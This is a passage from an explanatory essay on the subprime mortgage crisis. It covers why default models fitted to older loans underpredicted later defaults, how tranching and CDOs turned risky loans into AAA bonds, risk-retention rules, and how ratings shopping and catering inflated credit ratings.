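But the dataset does not show how many loans each lender sold, so these tests can only compare one year with another. Anything else that changed steadily over the decade could produce the same pattern. Underwriting software is an obvious possible cause, since lenders also used it for loans they kept. Part of the change also reflects more attention to risk. In 1997, a loan-to-value ratio 10 points higher went with an interest rate 0.3 percentage points higher, and by 2006 the difference was 1.15 points.

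For their main test, Rajan and colleagues built a default model similar in approach to LEVELS, using the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type and level of documentation. They fitted it to 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict what share of each later year's loans would default within two years.

| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Shortfall (points) |
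|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

The model underpredicted defaults every year, by a growing margin. Its predictions were a quarter below actual defaults for 2001 loans and more than half below for 2004 loans. It rated the 2004 loans only about half as risky as the 2001 loans, partly because the average credit score had risen from 611 to 639.

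Some of this apparent improvement probably has nothing to do with borrowers. The model uses a loan's interest rate as a sign of risk, and each percentage point off the rate cuts the predicted odds of default by about a fifth. Mortgage rates fell after 2000, but the model has no variable for the general level of rates. This fall would therefore have lowered its predictions even if borrowers were no safer, so the table's shortfalls overstate how much lenders' screening had worsened.

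As a placebo test, Rajan and colleagues predicted defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, using only loans from earlier years. The average errors were 0.91 and 0.97 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. So such a model could work tolerably well from one year to the next while lenders' habits were stable. However, mortgage rates had not yet dropped either, so the test does not address the problem of interest rates.

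The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores, high loan-to-value ratios and little documentation. Even when the model was refitted each year, the shortfall for 2006 loans was 20.1 points with low documentation and 9.8 with full documentation. The two kinds of loan were concentrated in much the same postal codes, so differences in local house prices are unlikely to explain the gap.

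Inflated incomes might explain it, though. Rajan and colleagues would count a lender's failure to catch an inflated income as a loss of soft information, as they do with inflated appraisals and manipulated credit scores. Their definition covers almost anything that makes a borrower riskier without showing up in the file, so their results are good evidence that something outside the file got worse, but weaker evidence about what it was.

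### Why refitting the model helped only partly

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas criticized using past statistical relationships to predict the effects of a new policy. He argued that people's behaviour depends on the conditions they face, so when those conditions change, the old relationships may no longer hold. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, closely resembles Goodhart's remark about the money supply from a year earlier. Rajan and colleagues apply it to mortgages. The link between a credit score and default depended on how lenders treated applicants with that score, and the growth of loan sales changed how lenders treated them.

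Rajan and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, refitting the model as new loans came in, for the last two years of their data. They then also added the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after each loan was made.

| Average shortfall (points) | 2005 loans | 2006 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to 1997–2000 loans | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Model refitted on all earlier years | 8.3 | 15.1 |
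| Refitted model with actual house prices | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Refitting removed about 40 percent of the error. It could not remove all the error because the refitted model still included older loans from more careful lenders in its average. In the example above, a model fitted to both lenders' loans would predict a default rate of 13.3 percent at a score of 610. If every lender then behaved like B, the prediction would still be 2.7 percentage points too low.

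A forecaster at the time would have done worse than the table suggests. The refitted model for 2006 loans used the two-year outcomes of 2005 loans, which nobody knew in full until the end of 2007. In January 2006, the newest loans with a complete two-year record were those from 2003.

About half of the refitted model's error remained after controlling for house prices. But the model had learned the effect of house prices from years when they were mostly rising, so it may have underestimated the effect of a fall. Statewide averages also hide steeper local falls. The remaining error therefore probably overstates the damage from weaker screening. The loans made from 2001 to 2004 are more convincing evidence of that damage. House prices kept rising for at least two years after those loans were made, yet the model predicted too few defaults, and controlling for house prices made little difference.

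Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, cite a similar result from An and colleagues (2012), whose model of subprime loans from 2003 underpredicted defaults on 2006 loans by roughly 40 percent. But Kiefer and Mayock doubt that securitization was the reason. Their data cover loans from 2004 to 2016, including many that lenders kept. Both logistic regression and machine-learning models became inaccurate when applied to loans from other years, and this continued after 2008, when the private-label market had almost disappeared. They suggest that what happens to borrowers after they take out a loan, such as a change in income or house prices, has no stable relationship to the information in the original loan file.

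This is a good reason to think that default models would have been unreliable even without securitization, but it does not fully replace the earlier explanation. General instability does not by itself explain why the errors were in the same direction for six years and grew as lenders sold more loans. Lenders also continued to sell most mortgages after 2008, through Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Ginnie Mae.

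The two explanations lead to different advice. Rajan and colleagues warn that using a longer loan history can make predictions worse, because it mixes loans from periods when lenders behaved differently. Kiefer and Mayock found that training on a mix of good and bad economic conditions generally made logistic regression more stable, though it did little for the random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Both could be right, because a longer history can include the effects of a recession on borrowers but not the behavior of lenders under incentives they have not yet faced.

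### How visible the decline was

In *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, Yuliya Demyanyk and Otto Van Hemert (2011) asked how each year's subprime loans would have performed if the borrowers, loan terms and economic conditions had been the same. With these held equal, they found that loan quality worsened for six years in a row before the crisis. Their result does not depend on the theory about soft information, and they describe the period as a classic lending boom and bust.

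They argue that analysts could have detected the problem well before 2007, but that rapidly rising house prices between 2003 and 2005 hid it by letting borrowers in difficulty sell or refinance. The figures from Rajan and colleagues fit this account. Actual defaults fell from 16.0 percent of 2001 loans to 11.9 percent of 2003 loans, so anyone who looked only at the default rate would have thought that lending was getting safer. The problem was visible only when actual defaults were compared with the rate expected for borrowers with those credit scores. By the end of 2005, records were complete for loans from three years, and all three years had done worse than the older loans implied. A careful analyst could have noticed this, but could not have predicted from it that a third of the 2006 loans would fail.

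Demyanyk and Van Hemert also conclude that securitizers were aware of the decline to some extent. Their evidence is that interest rates on loans with high loan-to-value ratios rose as those loans became riskier.

The rating agencies seem to have responded late. Standard & Poor's changed its LEVELS model in November 2007, raising predicted defaults on loans with no documentation by about 60 percent and relying less on the credit score. By then, prices of AAA subprime bonds had fallen sharply.

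Rajan and colleagues also tested whether the agencies had allowed for the problem earlier. An agency that expected more defaults than the old relationships implied should have required more subordination, the share of a pool that must be lost before a given tranche loses anything. In pools from 2005 and 2006 with many low-documentation loans, they found almost no relation between the model's error and the subordination beneath the AAA tranches. The test cannot establish that the agencies were careless, because part of the error came from a fall in house prices that they could not have known about.

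## How pools of risky loans became AAA bonds

To rate a bond backed by a pool of loans, an agency had to forecast how many of the loans would default and estimate how often losses would grow large enough to reach the bond. The second estimate made it possible for a pool of subprime loans to support bonds that mostly earned AAA ratings.

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the principle with two bonds. Each bond has a 10 percent chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. Someone who pools them can sell two new claims of $1 each. The junior claim pays only if both bonds pay, while the senior claim pays unless both default. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 1 percent of the time and the junior claim 19 percent. The total expected loss is still 20 cents, the same as on the original bonds, but the junior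 claim now bears 19 of those cents.

With a third bond in the pool, the three claims fail 27.1, 2.8 and 0.1 percent of the time. Two-thirds of the money is now in claims safer than any of the bonds behind them. But if the bonds always default together, the senior claim fails 10 percent of the time and is no safer than the bonds.

Mortgage defaults are partly correlated. Illness and divorce mostly affect households separately, while a recession or a fall in house prices affects many at once.

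### The order of losses

In a mortgage deal, the first protection for bondholders was usually excess spread, the interest left over after the trust had paid the bondholders and the servicer. For example, if borrowers pay 8 percent, the bonds pay an average of 5.5 percent and fees take 0.5 percent, 2 percent of the balance is available each year to cover losses. Excess spread shrinks when borrowers default or refinance, because they stop paying interest to the trust. Some deals also protected bondholders by making the total loan balance larger than the face value of the bonds.

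Losses beyond these cushions fell on the tranches, lowest first. *Credit Ratings and the Securitization of Subprime Mortgages* (Hull, 2010) describes the payment rules, which were more complicated. Interest went to the AAA tranches first. Principal repayments also went to the most senior tranche for an initial period. After that, all the tranches shared them if the pool was doing well. If losses or delinquencies passed a set level, principal went to the senior tranche first again.

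The tranches near the bottom could be very thin. In a 2006 deal from the Structured Asset Investment Loan Trust, the AAA tranches made up 83.25 percent of the pool, and three BBB tranches together made up about 2.8 percent. The lowest of the three made up 0.8 percent of the pool and had 1.6 percent subordination, so it would start losing money once pool losses passed 1.6 percent and would lose everything if they reached 2.4 percent.

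### Solving for the rating

When agencies rated companies, they combined analysis with judgment. For securitizations, according to Hull, they applied a model and were quite open about how it worked. Standard & Poor's and Fitch rated a tranche AAA if its modelled chance of loss matched that of an AAA corporate bond. Moody's compared expected losses instead. In Moody's records for 1970 to 2007, 0.1 percent of bonds initially rated AAA defaulted within five years, compared with 1.8 percent of bonds initially rated BBB.

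AAA bonds paid the least interest and were the easiest to sell, so an issuer wanted as many of them as possible. It could design the deal around the ratings, making the AAA tranches as large as the rating agency's model allowed, then the AA tranches, and so on down. It usually got the agency's ruling before settling the design.

A simple version of the usual model is enough to show the calculation. Loan i defaults if

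√ρ·M + √(1−ρ)·Zᵢ < Φ⁻¹(PD)

M stands for conditions that affect every borrower, such as house prices, and Zᵢ for the luck of borrower i. They are independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and low values mean bad conditions or bad luck. PD is the probability that a loan defaults. The correlation ρ runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much the shared conditions matter. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

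In a very large pool, individual luck averages out, so M alone determines the share of loans that default. That share is

Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) − √ρ·M)/√(1−ρ))

The pool's loss is this share times LGD, the loss given default, which is the fraction of a loan's balance that the lender fails to recover. A tranche with subordination K loses money only when M is low enough to push the pool's loss above K. The chance of this, for any K below LGD, is

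Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) − √(1−ρ)·Φ⁻¹(K/LGD))/√ρ)

Suppose PD is 10 percent, LGD is 40 percent and ρ is 10 percent, and ignore excess spread. Losses exceed 20 percent of the pool only if more than half the loans default. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is zero, so the formula reduces to Φ(−1.28/0.316), or Φ(−4.05). That is about one chance in 40,000, which makes a tranche with 20 percent subordination far safer than AAA requires. Losses exceed 10 percent if more than a quarter of the loans default. The probability of that is Φ(−2.03), or about 2.1 percent, which is roughly the historical default rate of a BBB bond.

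The AAA tranche needs at least 15 percent of the pool beneath it to keep its chance of loss to 0.1 percent. An issuer that left 20 percent of a $1 billion pool beneath the tranche would have sold $50 million less in AAA bonds than the model allowed.

The rating thus became a design target. A company rated AAA may be much safer than the rating requires, because nobody designed the company to only just qualify. A tranche made as large as the rating model allows has no such margin, so if the model is even slightly too optimistic, the tranche falls short of the AAA standard, even though nobody has lied about the loans or misapplied the model.

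### Building AAA bonds out of BBB tranches

Issuers could repeat the process with the tranches that had missed AAA. Suppose a CDO buys one tranche from each of 100 pools like the one above. Each tranche covers losses between 10 and 11 percent of its pool and has a 2.1 percent chance of losing money. Because the tranches are so thin, assume for now that any tranche that loses money loses all of it.

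If the pools fail independently, about two of the 100 tranches will fail on average, and the chance that more than eight fail is about 3 in 10,000. With 8 percent subordination, the CDO could then sell the other 92 percent as AAA bonds and more than meet the standard for that rating.

Suppose instead that the same M drives all 100 pools. Each pool is large, so they all have the same losses, and the 100 tranches start losing money at the same time. If the CDO's AAA slice has 30 percent subordination, it starts losing money when the pools' losses pass 10.3 percent, because by then each tranche has lost 30 percent of its value. This happens 1.8 percent of the time, about 18 times as often as a AAA rating allows. Extra subordination hardly helps, since a slice with 90 percent subordination would still lose money 1.3 percent of the time.

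Both versions use the correct default probability, loss given default and correlation within each pool, and the BBB ratings are reasonable in both. They differ only in whether the pools share a common cause of loss, which a BBB rating on a single tranche doesn't measure. In Hull's limiting case, the BBB tranches are infinitely thin and one factor drives every pool. The CDO's assets then lose either nothing or everything, so all of its own tranches, including the top one, should be rated BBB.

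Real pools fell somewhere between independent and identical. *The Risk of Tranches Created from Mortgages* (Hull and White, 2010) tested the agencies' ratings against the agencies' own criteria, and Hull's paper gives results for these intermediate cases. The table below assumes a 5 percent default rate, a 75 percent recovery on defaulted loans, and a CDO made from 100 tranches that each cover losses between 4 and 5 percent of a pool. The first column shows the share of the correlation within pools that comes from a factor common to all pools.

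| Share of correlation common to all pools | Subordination needed for AAA (ρ = 0.10) | Subordination needed for AAA (ρ = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | 14.5% |
| 25% | 16.1% | 37.9% |
| 50% | 36.2% | 69.1% |
| 75% | 66.3% | 95.2% |
| 95% | 98.3% | 99.9% |

The AAA slice usually made up more than half of such a CDO, leaving less than 50 percent subordination, which would be enough only in the upper part of the table. Hull argues that the lower part is more realistic. Studies of companies have found that defaults become more correlated in bad times, which are the times that matter for an AAA rating. Also, if each mortgage pool already contained loans from all over the country, combining 100 such pools could add little diversification.

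House prices were the obvious common factor. Coval and colleagues quote an investment manager's account of a March 2007 call with Fitch, whose staff reportedly said that their model assumed house prices would keep rising by a low to mid single-digit percentage. They said the model would break down completely if prices fell by 1 to 2 percent for an extended period, and they thought a 2 percent decline might damage tranches rated as high as AA or AAA.

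### Which AAA ratings could be justified

Hull and White conclude that the AAA ratings on ordinary mortgage bonds were "not totally unreasonable", but that the AAA ratings on CDOs made from BBB tranches cannot be justified.

The AAA tranches of ordinary mortgage bonds typically had 15 to 25 percent subordination. In the simplest version of Hull and White's model, which uses the bell curve above and a fixed recovery rate, an AAA rating requires subordination of 4.1 to 21.1 percent for default rates from 5 to 20 percent and correlations from 0.05 to 0.30. Most of these cases would justify the agencies' ratings. The harshest version makes extreme outcomes more likely and assumes that recoveries fall as defaults rise. It requires subordination of 15.0 to 48.7 percent, which would not justify most of the ratings.

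The milder verdict therefore depends on which model an analyst could reasonably have chosen in 2005, and the harsher model was also plausible. When many people default at once, lenders have to sell many houses into a falling market, so an analyst would expect them to recover less. Hull also relies on past subprime default rates of about 5 percent or less, well below the rates Rajan and colleagues found even for loans from before 2005, so they presumably counted defaults differently.

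The conclusion about the CDOs is more robust because it holds under nearly all the assumptions Hull and White tried. A CDO tranche with thin protection merits a AAA rating only if the pools are close to independent and extreme outcomes are no more common than under a bell curve.

Later downgrades fit this ranking. According to Heitfield (2017), by 2009 Standard & Poor's had downgraded 27 percent, by value, of the 2005 to 2007 mortgage bonds it had originally rated AAA, and recent CDOs backed by such bonds had fared even worse. Coval and colleagues report that 27 of 30 AAA tranches from CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007 were downgraded to "junk", meaning below BBB. A downgrade is a change in an agency's opinion, not a loss, and Merrill's deals came at an especially bad time, but an AAA bond should very rarely become junk within a year or two.

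### Sensitivity to the inputs

Coval and colleagues separately ask how much damage a modest error in a CDO's inputs would do. They simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each with a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years and a 50 percent recovery rate. In each pool, a middle tranche covered losses from 6 to 12 percent and a senior tranche covered losses above 12 percent. A second securitization then combined the 40 middle tranches and divided them into new tranches at the same percentages.

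They assumed that defaults in different pools were uncorrelated, which is the most favourable case for the second securitization. They then raised the true default probability and worked out what rating each tranche should have had. The table leaves out the pluses and minuses within each letter grade.

| Tranche | 5% default probability | 7.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First securitization, middle | BBB | B | CCC | CC |
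| First securitization, senior | AAA | AAA | A | BBB |
| Second securitization, middle | AAA | BBB | Below the scale | Below the scale |
| Second securitization, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | B |

The risk in the last row is especially easy to miss. At a default probability of 10 percent, twice the original estimate, the top tranche of the second securitization still qualifies for AAA, while the top tranche of the first has dropped to A. At 12.5 percent, the second securitization's top tranche has dropped to B, well below the first's. Testing it against a doubling of defaults would not have revealed this risk.

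This happens because diversification across pools protects against bad luck in a few of them, but not against underestimating the default probability in all of them. That error makes all 40 middle tranches riskier than estimated, even though their defaults are uncorrelated. The default models fitted to older loans underestimated default probabilities in this way.

Errors in estimating correlation have a similar effect. When Coval and colleagues raised the correlation within each pool from 20 to 60 percent, the expected payoff on the second securitization's middle tranche fell by 25 percent. The first securitization's middle tranche never lost more than about 10 percent, whatever the correlation.

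They propose that rating agencies treat the inputs as uncertain, for example by averaging over a range of plausible default probabilities instead of using one best guess. This would have been straightforward but would have produced far fewer AAA bonds.

A better estimate of default risk would still leave out the timing of defaults. A company can fail because of bad management even when the economy is doing well. The senior tranche of a large, diversified pool fails almost only when the economy is doing badly, which is when investors can least afford to lose money. Coval and colleagues compare these tranches to catastrophe insurance on the economy, and argue that buyers should have demanded much more interest than on a corporate bond with the same rating. Buyers thought the slightly higher yield they got was a bargain.

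### The same structures again and again

In *The Alchemy of CDO Credit Ratings*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) examined 3,912 tranches of collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), which are CDOs made from loans to companies, often ones that already have a lot of debt. Agencies rate these loans on the same scale as the bonds, so comparing the two ratings shows how much the structure improves the rating. The published version reports that the average loan rating was B in 85 percent of the CLOs, and that 63 percent of the CLOs used one of four main structures. That is less variety than would be expected if each deal had started from a fresh analysis of its assets.

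Some of this uniformity is innocent, since similar pools may need similar structures. But it also suggests that issuers had learned which designs would pass the agencies' models and kept using those designs. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), by the same two economists, points out that any mistake in a rating model would recur in every CDO designed with it. Ten CDOs bought from ten issuers could therefore all have had the same flaw, even if the investor thought that using different issuers spread the risk of a badly designed deal.

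CLOs are also evidence that the structure alone was not to blame. They turned B-rated loans into AAA bonds, but *The Half Trillion Dollar Ruling* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) cites some commentators who say that CLOs did considerably better than mortgage securities during the crisis. CLOs pooled whole loans to companies in many industries, while mortgage CDOs pooled thin tranches that all depended on house prices. Tranching does much less harm when the assets are not already tranches and do not share one dominant risk.

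### Making securitizers keep some of the risk

Congress responded to the crisis partly by trying to improve the loans that went into the pools. Section 941 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told regulators to make securitizers keep at least 5 percent of the credit risk of the assets they securitize. Its supporters expected a firm with its own money at stake to choose loans more carefully.

Six agencies adopted the detailed rule in 2014. According to a Federal Reserve memo (2014), a securitizer could keep a "horizontal" slice, which takes losses first, a "vertical" slice, which is a share of every tranche, or a combination. If a $1 billion pool loses $40 million, a securitizer with a 5 percent vertical slice loses $2 million, while one with a horizontal slice that covers the first $50 million of losses loses all $40 million.

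The rule has large exemptions. It took effect for home loans in December 2015 but does not apply to pools made up entirely of "qualified residential mortgages". Bratton and Levitin (2020) explain in *A Tale of Two Markets* that regulators gave this term the same meaning as "qualified mortgage" in the ability-to-repay rule. An early proposal would have limited these loans to 80 percent of the house's value, but the final rule has no such limit. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac satisfy the rule automatically because they guarantee their bonds. In practice, the rule affects only private-label deals that include home loans outside the "qualified" definition.

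Outside housing, the FDIC's *Six Federal Agencies Jointly Approve Final Risk Retention Rule* (2014) lists exemptions for commercial mortgages, business loans and car loans that meet strict underwriting standards. A law firm writing on JD Supra considered the commercial mortgage exemption too narrow to be of practical use in ordinary commercial property lending, so most commercial mortgage securities deals probably had to comply with the 5 percent rule.

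CLO managers challenged the rule in court. Most of them never own the loans, but instruct a separate legal entity to buy them. In February 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that such managers do not "transfer" assets and so are not securitizers under the Act. By one estimate, the rule could have shrunk the CLO market by 60 to 90 percent, but Bloomberg's *Wall Street's Hot CLO Machine Freed From Post-Crisis Rules* (2018) reports that CLO issuance rose 65 percent in 2017, when the rule was in force. Big managers had set up new vehicles to meet the requirement, while smaller ones struggled. Issuance could evidently grow under the rule, but that doesn't show that the loans got better.

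*Works of Friction?* (Demiroglu and James, 2009) provides more direct evidence from before the crisis. Demiroglu and James studied 526 deals backed by Alt-A mortgages from 2003 to 2007. Securitizers often kept the most junior tranche, so a lender that securitized its own loans usually had more to lose than one that sold them to another firm. By August 2009, pools had lost an average of 2.1 percent where the lender and the securitizer belonged to the same company, and 4.4 percent where they were unrelated. Riskier borrowers explain part of the gap, but a significant difference remained after Demiroglu and James controlled for the loans' visible characteristics and for house prices. This difference was largest in pools with many low-documentation loans.

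This supports the idea behind the rule, though lenders chose which loans to securitize themselves and which to sell to other firms, and they may have sold the ones they liked least. Demiroglu and James also found that deals between unrelated firms paid higher yields and had more subordination beneath their AAA tranches, which suggests that investors and rating agencies had noticed at least some of the extra risk.

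Bubb and Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Regulating Against Bubbles*, object that risk retention works only if securitizers know better than investors. In a housing bubble, they argue, securitizers are as optimistic about house prices as investors are and will willingly keep the risk. The rule might even make a crisis worse by concentrating mortgage losses in big financial firms. They would rather directly limit how much people can borrow relative to the value of the house or their income.

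The behaviour of the investment banks before 2008 partly supports this objection. According to Coval and colleagues, the banks were left with hundreds of billions of dollars of low-quality asset pools when the market collapsed. Some of these were deals they had not finished selling, but banks had also chosen to keep senior tranches that they thought were safe. Having far more than 5 percent at stake in some deals did not protect them.

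Retention also does not address the common factor. If it makes lenders more careful, the default probability in the formula falls, and every tranche becomes safer. But a CDO built from thin tranches of many such pools would still fail all at once in a bad enough housing market. Hull recommended that investors refuse resecuritizations altogether, and they largely did. Bratton and Levitin found that by 2020 mortgage CDOs had disappeared from the market, although no regulation prohibited them.

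## How competition for issuers' fees affected ratings

An issuer usually knew what rating an agency would give before paying for it, so it could fit its AAA tranche to the agency's model. If the issuer disliked the rating, it could try another agency.

Investors once paid for ratings by subscription. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by a US Senate subcommittee, the agencies switched to charging issuers in 1970. One advantage of this arrangement is that anyone can see the ratings for free. Mandel (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, defends it as a system built on transparency and reputation.

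The issuer-pays model is less dangerous when there are many issuers. Thousands of companies sell bonds, so an agency can offend one of them without losing much income. Mortgage securities came from a small number of banks that returned with new deals every few weeks. In a 2008 examination, the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), found that 12 firms had arranged 80 percent of the subprime mortgage deals in its sample. An agency that refused one deal could lose many later deals from the same bank.

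In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) describe how a bank obtained ratings for a CDO. The bank sent each agency a proposed structure and then stayed in close touch with the agency's analysts. If an analyst wanted more protection beneath the AAA tranche, the bank argued against it. The agencies did not discuss deals with each other, but the bank could choose what to tell one agency about another's indications. If an agency would not agree, the bank could pay it a small fee to break the contract, and investors would never learn of the disagreement.

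Eric Kolchinsky, who ran a CDO group at Moody's, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he "was able to say no to just one particularly questionable deal" during his tenure. The bank took that deal to another agency and got the two AAA ratings it wanted.

### Shopping with honest agencies

Ratings shopping means seeking several agencies' preliminary ratings and buying only the most favourable. It can bias the published ratings even if every agency is honest.

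Suppose the correct size for a deal's AAA tranche is 80 percent of the pool. Three agencies estimate it independently, and each is equally likely to be 5 points too low, exactly right or 5 points too high. The issuer publishes only the highest estimate. At least one estimate is too high in 19 cases out of 27, and all three are too low in one. The published size therefore averages 83.3 percent, although no agency is biased. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, since picking the highest estimate also picks the error most favourable to the issuer.

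The bias depends on how much the agencies disagree. If their errors were 15 points instead of 5, the published size would average 90 percent, and if they always agreed there would be no bias. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, and for most of that period upgrades were more common than downgrades, so the conflict of interest alone cannot explain why ratings became inflated when they did. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that securities became more complex and that agencies disagreed more about complex securities, which made shopping worthwhile.

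But the effect nearly disappears if investors insist on two ratings. An issuer that needs any two of the three agencies to accept its AAA tranche can make the tranche only as large as the second-highest estimate allows. In the example, the second-highest estimate averages exactly 80 percent. If the two ratings have to come from Moody's and S&P, the lower of their estimates sets the limit, and the tranche is on average slightly too small. Most AAA-rated CDO tranches did have ratings from both.

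Investors could also correct for shopping if they knew how many agencies the issuer had approached. In the example, they would subtract 3.3 points.

### Catering, and the limits of reputation

Ratings catering means that an agency loosens its standards to match a rival's and win business. When accused of this, the agencies replied that catering would be self-defeating, because issuers pay for ratings only as long as investors trust them.

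Concern for its reputation deters an agency from inflating a rating only if the expected loss from getting caught exceeds the fee. The fee for rating a typical CDO was about $500,000, according to a 2007 S&P price list that Griffin and colleagues cite. Suppose that an agency would lose roughly $20 million of future profit if investors caught it. Inflating the rating would then be profitable if the chance of getting caught were below about 2.5 percent. That chance is low during a housing boom because even a badly rated bond performs well for a while. But a boom also makes future business more valuable, which increases the loss from getting caught, so reputation can still deter inflated ratings.

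Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, conclude from a formal model that reputation disciplines an agency only if enough of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. By the mid-2000s these products had become a major source of the agencies' income. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, add that the value of a reputation changes with fee income, default rates and competition for analysts, whom an agency may struggle to keep when banks are hiring.

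*The credit ratings game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) combines catering and shopping with investors who take ratings at face value. Such investors matter because an agency gains little by inflating ratings if every buyer discounts them. In the model, two competing agencies serve investors worse than a monopoly would, provided the agencies' rating policies stay the same, because a second agency gives the issuer, who is the customer, another chance at a good rating.

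Cole and Cooley, however, argue in *Rating Agencies* that reputation keeps ratings sound in equilibrium, whoever pays for them. They blame unsound ratings on regulators' reliance on ratings. Theory alone does not settle the disagreement, because the result of each of these models depends on assumptions about how quickly investors learn and how much the agency stands to lose.

### Ratings that went beyond the model

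The best way to look for catering to issuers is to compare what an agency's model allowed with what the agency approved. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, measured the difference for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three big agencies, which their later work identifies as S&P.

Griffin and Tang call this gap an adjustment. Adjustments added an average of 12.1 percentage points to the AAA tranche, and 84 percent were upward.

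An upward adjustment is not necessarily improper. The agencies said openly that a committee decided each rating and considered factors the model left out, such as the manager's experience or insurance on the bonds. Griffin and Tang checked several of these factors and found they did not explain the adjustments. The best predictor was how little AAA the model supported. In the fifth of deals where the model supported the least, it supported an AAA tranche of 42.6 percent, and the agency approved 69.4 percent. In the fifth where it supported the most, the average adjustment was about zero. The agency seems to have been raising AAA tranches to a conventional size regardless of what was in the pool.

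CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. This should not have happened if the committees had been using real extra information. Griffin and Tang report the same pattern in the published 2012 version.

They also found that the agency often ran its model with a looser default standard than the one it advertised. Of the AAA-rated CDOs that closed before April 2007, only 1.4 percent met the agency's own default standard for AAA, and more than nine in ten met only the standard for AA. The looser standard added just 2.7 points to the average AAA tranche. From around 1 April 2007, most new CDOs met the advertised standard exactly.

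Griffin and Tang estimate that without the adjustments and the looser standard, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average, which would have reduced the value of the 916 CDOs by about $86 billion. That figure probably overstates the harm, because an oversized tranche fails the AAA test as a whole even though most of it would have qualified if the issuer had made the tranche smaller.

### Separating shopping from catering

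Griffin and colleagues compared S&P with Moody's because data from a single agency cannot show whether that agency was responding to a rival. The table lists the predictions they tested.

| Comparison | Shopping alone | Catering | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDOs with both agencies' ratings, against CDOs with one | Both-rated do better | Both-rated do no better | Both-rated did worse on most measures |
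| Adjustments when the rival's assumptions are more lenient | No larger | Larger | Larger |
| Later downgrades after a large adjustment | No worse | Worse | Worse |
| Later downgrades by the agency that first saw more risk | Same as the rival's | Harsher than the rival's | Harsher |

The first comparison uses 2,790 CDOs with $1.8 trillion of AAA tranches. Moody's and S&P both rated 84.7 percent of these tranches by value. Where both rated a tranche and at least one gave it AAA, the other agreed 96.3 percent of the time by value. Investors trusted the second opinion enough to accept yields about 0.05 percentage points lower on CDOs that both agencies had rated. Even a reduction of 0.04 points, a more cautious estimate, was worth about $1.5 million to the issuer of an average deal, three times the cost of the extra rating.

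The trust was misplaced. The odds of an "event of default", a formal breach of the deal's terms, were 28 percent as high for CDOs rated by only one of the two agencies as for CDOs rated by both, or 37 percent as high after adjusting for the yield at issue. S&P also downgraded the CDOs it had rated without Moody's less severely than those both had rated, but Moody's downgrades showed no such difference after adjusting for yield. Only 11 percent of the deals had a single rating, and those deals may have been unusual in ways the data do not capture.

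Benmelech and Dlugosz found some support for ratings shopping, because mortgage and other asset-backed bonds with a single rating suffered more downgrades. Griffin and colleagues point out that this earlier work looked at the bonds inside CDOs, not the CDOs themselves, and that its data stopped in January 2008, before most of the damage. *Lemons and CDOs* (2012) also casts doubt on the idea that extra ratings were a sign of quality. The securities that went into CDOs were more likely than others to have ratings from all three agencies, yet their downgrades were at least twice as severe.

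Griffin and colleagues had both agencies' model inputs for 716 CDOs. The agencies' estimates of default probability differed by 30 percent on average, and their estimates of correlation by 57 percent. In a common model, these differences implied AAA tranches that differed in size by 10.5 percent, yet the published ratings were nearly always identical. When Moody's model allowed 10 percent more AAA than S&P's, S&P added about 7 percent to its own result. Moody's added about 3.5 percent when S&P's assumptions about the pool implied 10 percent more AAA.

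These two numbers should be compared with some caution because both depend on S&P's model result. S&P's adjustment is the actual AAA size minus S&P's model result, and the gap between the agencies is Moody's model result minus S&P's, so a low S&P result makes both larger. If the market expected AAA tranches of around 75 percent, the two would move together even if nobody at S&P thought about Moody's.

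When S&P had initially judged a pool riskier than Moody's did but had given it the same AAA rating, S&P later downgraded it further than Moody's did. Each agency apparently returned to its original opinion. These downgrades are harder to explain away, and they are good evidence that the initial agreement did not reflect the results of the analysts' own methods, whether the pressure came from a rival's leniency or from a market convention about deal size. Shopping still mattered, since an agency has no reason to match its rival unless the issuer can go to another agency.

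### Mortgage bonds, large issuers and Fitch

CDOs were the most extreme case. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery studied ordinary mortgage bonds in *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (2010). Their sample of 3,144 subprime and Alt-A deals from 2001 to 2007 contained 12.1 million loans and covered nearly 90 percent of the market.

On average, the subordination beneath the AAA tranches of subprime deals rose until the end of 2004 and then stayed roughly flat until mid-2007, even though the loans were getting riskier. After controlling for the riskiness of the loans and the other protections in each deal, Ashcraft and colleagues found that subordination rose from 2001 to 2004 and then fell significantly between early 2005 and mid-2007. Standards therefore declined when the volume of deals and fees was at its peak, rather than steadily throughout the boom. The reputation models predict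 that agencies will be most lenient at such a peak.

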